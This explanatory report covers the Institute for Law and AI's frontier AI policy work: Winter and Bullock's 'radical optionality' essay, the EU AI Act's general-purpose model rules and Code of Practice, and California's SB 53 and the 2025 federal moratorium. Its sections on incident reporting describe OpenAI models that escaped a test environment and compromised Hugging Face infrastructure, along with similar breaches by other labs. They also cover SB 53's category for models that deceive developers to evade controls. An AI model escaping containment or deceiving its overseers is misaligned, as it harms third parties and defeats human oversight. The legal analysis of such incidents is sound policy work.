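# The Institute for Law and AI's work on frontier AI regulation under Christoph Winter

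## The institute, Winter's role, and the case for building government capacity first

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that studies how the law should deal with advanced artificial intelligence and advises governments, companies and academics on the subject. Christoph Winter, an assistant professor of law and AI at the University of Cambridge, founded and directs the institute. Much of its work concerns the most capable AI models. It studies what European law requires of the companies that build them, what American states may require, and how a legislature should decide which models a law should cover.

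The organisation began as the Legal Priorities Project, which aimed to reduce existential risk and help future generations through legal research. According to *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, the project started in 2020 and grew out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and the forum is its discussion site. LawAI's own *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* dates the start to 2019, when Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard and launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. The group studied pandemic preparedness and institutional design, among other things, before it decided that AI was the most important legal problem of the time and dropped the rest.

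LawAI now has three teams. US Law and Policy works on current American bills and executive orders, EU Law focuses on the parts of the EU AI Act that govern general-purpose models, and Legal Frontiers develops ideas that no legislature has yet taken up. The staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, and the institute spent $5.1 million that year, about 71% of it on staff, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. Foundations and individual donors fund it. LawAI also takes part in the debates it analyses. In 2025 its US team drafted model legislation, reviewed proposed policy and briefed congressional staff.

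Winter did only some of this work himself. In 2025 he advised the European AI Office on the Code of Practice, the voluntary document developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. He co-wrote LawAI's articles on law-following AI and on compute thresholds. His LawAI staff page, *Prof Christoph Winter*, also lists two 2024 articles, on defining "frontier model" in law and on rules that miss their purpose. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow, and Mackenzie Arnold, who leads the US team, wrote the commentary on federal attempts to override state AI laws. Gabriel Weil wrote the 2025 paper on liability, and Matthijs Maas wrote the institute's book on global AI governance.

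### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though each law defines the term differently. Preemption means that US federal law overrides state law. A transparency requirement obliges a company to publish information about a model or its safety policies. A reporting requirement obliges the company to give information to a government body, usually in confidence, so it can cover trade secrets and security details that the company could not safely publish.

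Ex ante rules impose duties before harm occurs, such as a duty to test a model before release, while ex post rules impose consequences afterwards, as when a court makes a company pay for damage. The two overlap in effect, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take care beforehand.

Law-following AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf but are designed to refuse actions that break the law. Winter recommended them to a European Parliament committee in July 2025 on democratic grounds. He argued that laws come out of public deliberation, whereas a company chooses its model's values alone, and that a law-following agent can adjust when legislators change the law. He also argued that an agent built only to obey will follow bad orders.

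### Radical optionality

In April 2026 Winter and Bullock published the essay that now guides the institute's choice of projects. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while rapidly building the staff, the information channels and the legal powers to regulate later. Some safety rules do slow innovation, they concede in the announcement, LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), but others cost almost nothing, and governments should adopt those aggressively. The argument has four assumptions:

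1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Its capabilities, benefits and risks, and the best ways to handle them, are profoundly uncertain.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
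4. The institutions that could provide this oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption. Bullock (2026) restated the case in July using a weaker assumption, that there is some possibility of transformative AI within about 15 years.

They have some sympathy for leaving AI to the market. They note that overregulation of nuclear power arguably cost hundreds of thousands of lives through air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. But nobody defends a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI comes to matter on the battlefield as much as fission did, a government will eventually intervene, and it will do so badly if it hasn't hired staff and learned about AI beforehand. On their reading, a consistent libertarian position depends on an unstated doubt that AI will ever become that powerful.

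The strict precautionary principle bans any activity until its proponent proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject it because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They spend longer on a subtler version, which holds that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that restraint in democracies would leave the research to authoritarian states. They also don't trust regulators to write good rules in advance. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They accept the milder EU version of precaution, which weighs the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating.

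The strategy is "radical" because of how much governments would spend on it. The 20 April version of the essay calls for "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who warmly recommends the essay in his newsletter *Import AI 456*, quotes the published text as "an extraordinary amount". In the April version, Winter and Bullock add that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the remaining 5% chance of some good effect would justify the cost a thousand times over.

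Most of the measures they list are ways for governments to learn things:

- transparency and reporting requirements, followed by audits of whether companies keep to their own safety policies;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- channels for sharing information between agencies and with allied governments;
- government testing of models, and support for independent testers;
- security standards to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft;
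- faster and better-paid government hiring.

They also want definitions that a regulator can update, and no broad preemption of state laws before a federal framework exists.

They describe a gap in whistleblower protection. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage them, and a dangerous model may not break any law. They give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal. They support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act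 was due to begin in August 2026, but reports of dangers that break no law remain mostly unprotected.

Hiring matters most to Winter and Bullock. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, has a budget of roughly $10 million a year, while Meta reportedly offered a single researcher €190 million. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times CAISI's funding. They suggest higher pay and a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call up in an emergency. In Brussels, they also suggest less pressure to balance posts among nationalities.

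### How far the assumptions carry the conclusion

The four assumptions support building capacity. If oversight is coming and takes years to prepare, starting early risks little and guards against being unprepared. The other half of the strategy, holding off on substantive rules, also depends on three further premises: that early rules are usually poorly targeted, that they are hard to undo, and that new technology usually does more good than harm. Winter and Bullock argue for all three, though they call the last a rough heuristic. Someone who accepts all four assumptions but thinks early rules are easy to fix could reasonably want licensing now.

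The fourth assumption also creates a difficulty. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If legislation is that slow, a well-staffed agency without legal authority may be unable to regulate when it needs to. They mention rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, which would help, but they propose no trigger. A reader commenting on Bullock's article made the same point, that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option to regulate.

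The 95% example makes a strong case for governments to spend far more than they do now, but not for "almost unlimited" spending. A measure with a 5% chance of success breaks even if its benefit when it works is 20 times its cost. For a thousandfold return, the benefit must be 20,000 times the cost. Doubling CAISI's budget would cost about $10 million, so a thousandfold return would require a benefit of $200 billion, which is not absurd compared with the effects of an industrial revolution. A $10 billion programme would need a benefit of $200 billion to break even, but a thousandfold return would require $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The calculation also doesn't help governments choose between measures that compete for political capital, which is scarcer than money.

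The example also omits the possibility that a measure does damage. A 5% chance of great harm cancels a 5% chance of equally great good. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive interventions. But their spending argument, like the extinction argument they reject, relies on a small probability multiplied by an enormous stake, and it holds only for measures that could not do enormous harm.

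The claim that companies would bear negligible burdens is most plausible for narrow reporting duties. The Biden administration proposed a rule that, by the essay's estimate, would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. No affected company objected to the basic idea in the public consultation, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. The estimate covers only sending the emails, not the safety tests and security measures they would describe. The added burden would be small for a company that already does that work but might be larger for a newcomer. Audits would cost more than reporting, as Winter and Bullock admit, and a regulator that can update a definition can also widen it. It would be safer to describe the burdens as small for the largest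 developers than as negligible.

### Objections

Flexible rules can weaken democratic control, for instance when an agency skips public consultation in order to act quickly. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something far less democratic, such as the secret state-run AI project that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted. Their argument makes a comparison with the worst case and doesn't resolve a legal problem they also mention. The US Supreme Court has been narrowing what Congress may delegate to agencies, and if the courts strike down a delegation, it won't keep any options open.

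They have a stronger answer to the view that private governance is enough. The best-known proposals, from Dean Ball and from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, would have private bodies regulate, but both need a competent government office to license those bodies or revoke their licences. An industry group also cannot force a defecting company to comply.

A harder objection to answer is that regulators with new powers will find reasons to use them, or that a government will turn them on its opponents. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected officials, and argue that measures such as reporting, testing and hiring are not easily abused. They left wider emergency powers off their list because of the risk of abuse, and cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a case of a government apparently misusing such powers. They also suggest that officials use only law-following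 AI. Clark agrees with every recommendation but doubts the claim about abuse, arguing that a motivated government can do much more with a power than its drafters imagined.

Events tested this two months after the essay appeared. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide that night, as R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts. The department partly reversed the order after about two and a half weeks. Its export-control chief told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the models' risks, S&P Global reported, but a Harvard Law Review blog essay noted that Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few named countries. By October, the administration had still not released its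 AI framework, but Conner (2026) was describing it as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the law and security publication Lawfare.

The episode offers some support to each side. Lutnick needed no new agency or statute, so keeping regulators weak would not have protected Anthropic. But the framework grew out of an executive order that nominally set up voluntary testing, and the essay lists testing among the measures that are hard to abuse. Before the month was out, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as involuntary preapproval in practice. White House oversight, one of the safeguards Winter and Bullock name, is little use when the administration itself is applying the pressure. Law-following AI would not have helped either, since a cabinet secretary can sign a letter without any AI agent. Whether this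 was abuse remains in dispute. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected retaliation against Anthropic, while an official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to flaws in its model.

Critics who want fewer rules had made the general point without addressing the essay. The James Madison Institute argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from the companies, and these may not stay benign. An option is worth having only if its holder can leave it unused, and government powers can outlast their purpose. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* describes how Congress set parts of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005 and then extended them several times.

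Other writers want stronger regulation. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, faults the June executive order for creating the framework of a workable regime but leaving it voluntary. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, holds that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Winter and Bullock argue that people who want more should still back these measures, as the ones with a chance of passing. That is fair, but it assumes that modest laws do not use up the political appetite for stronger ones. On reporting, at least, the two sides differ little, because the reporting proposed in the essay is also compulsory. Arnold spoke with more urgency at a panel on AI agents that had escaped their containment. LawAI quotes him as calling companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asking for mandatory incident reporting,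 with powers to investigate, before the next major incident.

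## Advice on and interpretation of the EU rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has a compulsory reporting rule of the kind Arnold asked for, though lawyers disagree about how much it covers. The rule is part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Under the Act, a GPAI model is one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider must document its model and adopt a copyright policy. If the model carries systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives four further duties:

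- evaluate the model, including by attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises GPAI models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

The Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the Commission can also designate models as posing it.

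### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing a company must do. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to fill that gap. Its Safety and Security Chapter covers only models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text on an unofficial site.

The chapter's ten commitments are built around two documents. The first is a framework describing how the company manages systemic risk in general, and the second is a report that the company must write on each model before putting it on the market. For example, a company training a model that might help criminals break into computer networks would work out how such attacks could happen, test the model's hacking ability and estimate the risk. It would then compare the result with the limit set in its framework, and add safeguards or hold the model back if the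 risk was too high. The AI Office receives both documents, and the public gets summaries where necessary. A company need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show compliance in some other way. The Code also states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

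### Winter's part in it

LawAI, Winter's own institute, says he "performed a unique legal advisory role" for the AI Office on the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter, but the description doesn't identify any provision he advised on. He was not one of the nine independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, who led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs. His advice may have mattered a good deal or very little, and there is no basis for crediting a particular clause to him.

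### Criticisms of the Code

Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act has some basis in the text. Signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, whereas the Act's preamble ties providers' obligations to the moment a model goes on the market. The usual reply, that the Code is voluntary, is fair for a company with the lawyers to design its own route to compliance, but less useful to a small company.

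The complaint about uncertainty also has some merit. In October 2026, more than a year after companies became subject to the underlying duties, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret a single commitment, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and adds a checklist.

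Civil society groups, by contrast, objected that threats to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, are not among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company considers threats to fundamental rights only as part of its general search for risks. One answer is that the chairs read the Act as covering only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the Act's definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights, so a rights violation that only the most capable models make possible should count. The Code leaves companies to identify such violations themselves.

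Carey (2025) makes a broader version of this point in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the concept of systemic risk is so open-ended that the Act leaves private companies to decide what counts. The Code partly supports his argument, because each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. However, signatories must send those criteria to the AI Office, which can challenge them if it has enough staff to review them properly. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), written before the final version of the Code was published, raises the opposite concern, that ambiguities in the law give the AI Office substantial discretion. These claims can both be true, because the company decides first and the regulator later judges whether its decision was good enough.

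The chairs and vice-chairs asked for regular updates to the chapter, perhaps every two years, and for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers to reach the AI Office. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, and warned that the Act's computation threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

### The Cambridge Commentary

LawAI's other large European project is a reference book on the law, which it is producing with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, with Winter as general editor. LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) describes the book as the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's GPAI provisions. The commentary began in April 2026 with Chapter V of the Act, which contains Article 55, and further chapters are to follow.

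The commentary aims to show where the text is clear, where it is ambiguous, and what the strongest arguments are on each side, whereas legal commentaries often argue for one reading of each provision. Contributors who prefer a reading must say so. Winter's reason for this approach is that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The approach suits a law that courts have had little chance to interpret, and the commentary should stay useful longer than a list of answers would. It is less helpful to compliance officers who need a definite answer quickly.

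Winter advised the AI Office on a document that applies Article 55, and he now edits a scholarly work on what Article 55 means. LawAI also reports that two of its former research scholars joined the AI Office in 2025 and that two more, along with a former summer fellow, were due to follow in 2026. None of this shows bias, and people who know the drafting history can explain the text better than most. Setting out both sides of each dispute is only a partial safeguard against bias, since an editor still influences which arguments count as the strongest.

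### When a modified model becomes a new one

The Act does not specify how far a company can change a model before it becomes a different model. Recital 97, in the preamble, states that developers may modify or fine-tune a GPAI model into a new one. A new model needs its own documentation and perhaps its own risk report, and whoever puts it on the market becomes its provider. The Commission, law firms and academic researchers have all tried to define when a modified model counts as new.

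Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses about a third or more of the computation that went into the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains this test for the law firm's clients. A working draft applied the same test to original developers, but Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) points out that the final version no longer appears to do so. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final version instead uses the idea of a lifecycle. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from a mass of data, and whatever the same developer later builds on that run is still the same model.

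Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of computation) to train, and somebody trains it further with another 1.5 × 10^25, half the original amount. The result would count as a new model if an outside company did the further training, but as the same model if the original developer did it.

The lifecycle reading has practical advantages. A developer that updates its model every few weeks can revise one report instead of starting again each time, and it can't avoid its duties by calling the latest version a research prototype. One objection to this reading is that Recital 97 makes no distinction between developers and outsiders. Another is that training after the first run can change a model's abilities greatly, so two versions of "the same" model may pose quite different risks.

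Computation is also a crude test for outsiders, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal to look at changes in behaviour, measured directly or through proxies. That would follow the risk more closely, but with direct measurement a company would have to test its modified model before it knew which duties applied to it.

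The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company would be unwise to rely on a different reading unless it is prepared to defend it in court.

### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

This question arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a commentary that LawAI lists among its publications, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required a report in this case but might not require one for future incidents.

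Taken together, the Act's provisions make a report compulsory only if three conditions hold:

1. The company provides a GPAI model with systemic risk.
2. The model involved falls within the Act. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
3. The event is a "serious incident".

OpenAI easily meets the first condition, but similar cases could have different outcomes under the second. On the Commission's lifecycle reading, a test version from the same training run as a released model is part of that model, so the Act covers it. A test version from a new training run, with nothing yet released, looks like excluded research. Even if both versions broke into the same company in the same way and did the same damage, the duty to report would depend on whether the version shared a training run with a released model.

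Some lawyers think the Act reaches further than this. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the law. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines an extensive reading of "placing on the market" that could cover models used only internally. The main obstacle to this reading is the preamble, under which the obligations apply "once" a model is on the market. But the same passage exempts earlier use for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. This supports the extensive reading, because a company whose staff already rely on an unreleased model for everyday work is not using it solely for research. The argument is much harder to apply to a model that escapes during a pure test.

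The third condition is uncertain too. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Industry has complained that these terms are vague, and it is unclear whether a break-in at a software platform would count as serious harm to property. The definition also refers to an AI system, meaning a product built around a model, while Article 55 regulates models. Carey had criticised the Act for a blind spot between the two, which affects this case. The Code is more specific and gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but it is voluntary and cannot widen the statute.

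So one can read the same provisions and conclude, as the consultant Hennis (2026) does in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, that the report was perhaps a courtesy. The Commission has at least made voluntary filing less risky, since its reporting template makes clear that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

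Voluntary reporting soon proved a poor substitute for a clear rule. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. The exclusion for research made sense when legislators imagined that the danger started at release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since disclosed that models got into outside organisations' systems during testing, as Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. To hear about such events reliably, the EU will probably have to amend the definition.

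### Biological risk

LawAI's *Research* page lists its report on managing biological risks from GPAI models under the Act, published in the same month as Bastians and Herbosch's article. The law is fairly simple for a general chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen. If the model carries systemic risk, Article 55 applies, and signatories of the Code must always include biological weapons among the risks they assess.

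Specialised models are harder to classify. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, may be powerful within biology without performing the "wide range of distinct tasks" that makes a model general-purpose. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, find the Act's wording ambiguous on this point. They conclude that it would be desirable for providers of such models to have the systemic-risk duties, but that doesn't settle what the Act means. The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but only if the model is general-purpose, so someone would first have to show that being good at many biological tasks is enough to qualify.

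### Winter's recommendations and the first months of enforcement

A week after the Code came out, Winter called for a stronger AI Office at the same parliamentary hearing where he recommended law-following AI. He said the office "tasked with overseeing the entire industry" had a smaller budget than the €190 million Meta had reportedly offered one researcher. He and Bullock later compared the same figure with CAISI's budget.

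The comparison proves little because it sets a reported pay offer, which may cover several years, against an annual budget. It also doesn't show how many people the office needs, whereas the Code's chairs gave figures. They wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They also wanted faster hiring, higher pay for technical experts, and a unit with time to follow developments at the frontier, because no one was assigned to do so at the time.

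The office has needed such people since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over GPAI models took effect. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with annual sales of €20 billion would be €600 million.

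The first formal step came within the month. On 29 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received requests, which concerned systemic risk. Receiving a request does not mean that a provider has a model with systemic risk, but 30 is at least twice the number of companies the chairs had in mind when they wrote the chapter, and the office has to assess every answer.

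By October attention had narrowed to the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, and asked about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disputed whether the Act applied, for the same reasons that make the reporting duty uncertain.

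This record supports Winter's second recommendation better than his budget comparison did. The office asked the companies for more information, when an understaffed one could have accepted what they chose to send. In November it also gave the Act's Advisory Forum a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That review is close to the foresight work the chairs had found missing. More staff would help the office judge the companies' answers, but would not give it legal authority over a model that the Act doesn't cover. According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission was still questioning the two companies, while civil society groups were pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement.

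## Analysis of state AI laws and federal attempts to override them

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 55, so binding duties of this kind come from the states. California legislated first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has since passed a law too. All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). LawAI's authors have suggested improvements to the Californian law and have written more about whether the federal government can or should override such laws.

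SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduce that risk, use outside assessors, and protect unreleased model weights (Mayer Brown, 2025). A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Every three months, the companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The maximum fine is $1 million. RAISE imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for an incident report.

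SB 53 explicitly covers models that a company uses only in-house, while lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act does. But SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market, a weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The company must keep the commitments in its own framework, but it decides what those commitments are.

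### Proposals for California

LawAI staff first tried to influence California's policy before SB 53 took its final form. A working group convened by Newsom published a draft report on frontier AI in March 2025. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) responded the next month in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, speaking for themselves rather than the institute.

Weil and colleagues most sharply criticized the draft's whistleblower protections. If a reported danger broke no law, the draft seemed to protect the employee only if the danger violated the company's own policies. Employees at a company with no safety policies would have no protection for such reports, and companies would have a reason to weaken their policies because stricter ones would create more grounds for protected complaints. Weil and colleagues proposed the "substantial and specific danger" test from federal whistleblower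 law, which the AI Whistleblower Protection Act also uses. They also wanted a secure government hotline, since a warning is of little use if no official is responsible for acting on it.

Other comments asked for a competent body to keep the law's definitions up to date, and warned against safe harbours, which shield a company from lawsuits if it meets certain requirements. They argued that publishing a safety policy is not enough to earn that protection.

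State senator Scott Wiener drew on the working group's recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025, according to his office's press release. LawAI's comments may have influenced the statute through those recommendations, but the press release doesn't establish that they did. When LawAI's staff commented, SB 53 already protected employees who disclosed "critical risks", and they cited it as a good example. Later amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made the summaries of internal-use risk confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

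The quality of those summaries matters more because they are confidential and outsiders can't check them. The statute largely leaves the company to decide what to include, and in September 2026 LawAI published an explainer for technical staff on how to approach the task. To help the state, a summary would need to identify each substantially more capable model in internal use, its safeguards and the remaining risk, though a company could probably satisfy the text of the law with much less.

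In October, LawAI recommended amendments to California's incident reporting provisions, which the legislature had also narrowed by limiting several kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. The final definition depends largely on death or injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. If a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's servers but nobody is hurt, the escape alone does not trigger a report. One category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Whether it would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face depends on whether the models deceived anyone or only escaped.

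Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. The request strongly supports amending the definition because it came from the company responsible for the incident.

### The 2025 moratorium

These improvements would not matter if Congress stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, with a few exceptions. Republicans had put it in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps non-budgetary policy out of such bills. A provision that doesn't directly affect spending or revenue can survive only if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does.

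The House version accompanied a $500 million appropriation for modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems. LawAI argued in a commentary that it "strains credulity" to call a nationwide ban on state AI regulation a necessary condition of an IT upgrade. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the provision to offer states $500 million in new money if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. The money would come through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the reconciliation rules, accepted this link between the funding and the condition. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) described the decision as surprising.

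*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argues that two problems remained. The first was that the bill put at risk money that states had already been awarded. One subsection limited the moratorium to states that accepted new funds. But as *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains, another let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, without specifying which funds. A state that accepted $5 million of the new money and turned out to have broken the moratorium, even by accident, could lose an earlier award of $1 billion. A state that refused the new money faced less risk, but if the department took back its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get the money again.

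The second problem was that private companies could probably enforce the moratorium. The text stated that no participating state "may enforce" a law regulating AI. The Supreme Court had read similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing airlines to sue, so an AI company could presumably ask a court to block a state law, or use the moratorium as a defence. Arnold and Bullock argued that this breached the Byrd Rule because a right for outsiders to sue, unlike a promise by the state, is not an ordinary condition of a grant.

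The argument about existing funds is the stronger of the two because it follows from the wording of the bill. The airline comparison is weaker because the airline law bound every state outright, whereas the moratorium bound only states that took a grant, and a court might have treated it as a contract between each state and the department. The Center for American Progress, which also analysed the text, described the withholding of funds as the main enforcement mechanism. Bullock and Arnold say only that private enforcement was probable. Both defects could be fixed, as they acknowledged in their memo, so the Byrd Rule could have forced a redraft without blocking the moratorium.

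Late on 29 June, a new draft shortened the moratorium to five years and included changes meant to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She wanted to protect laws on child sexual abuse material and her state's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to imitate a musician's voice without permission. The moratorium already exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that treat AI like any other technology. According to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, this exemption meant that a general ban on deceiving consumers, for example, could still apply to AI. The new draft listed the laws Blackburn wanted to protect as examples of generally applicable laws, but exempted them only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

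In *The AI Moratorium*, published that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the condition defeated the purpose of the amendment. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden is disproportionate almost by definition. A comma separated the condition from the list, which suggests that it applied to every item. Defenders of the draft could reply that it applied only to the last item, the common law, but judge-made law of general scope is the item least likely to single out AI. The new test also made the exemption less certain for laws that R Street's reading would have left in place, such as those on facial recognition and data protection.

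The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

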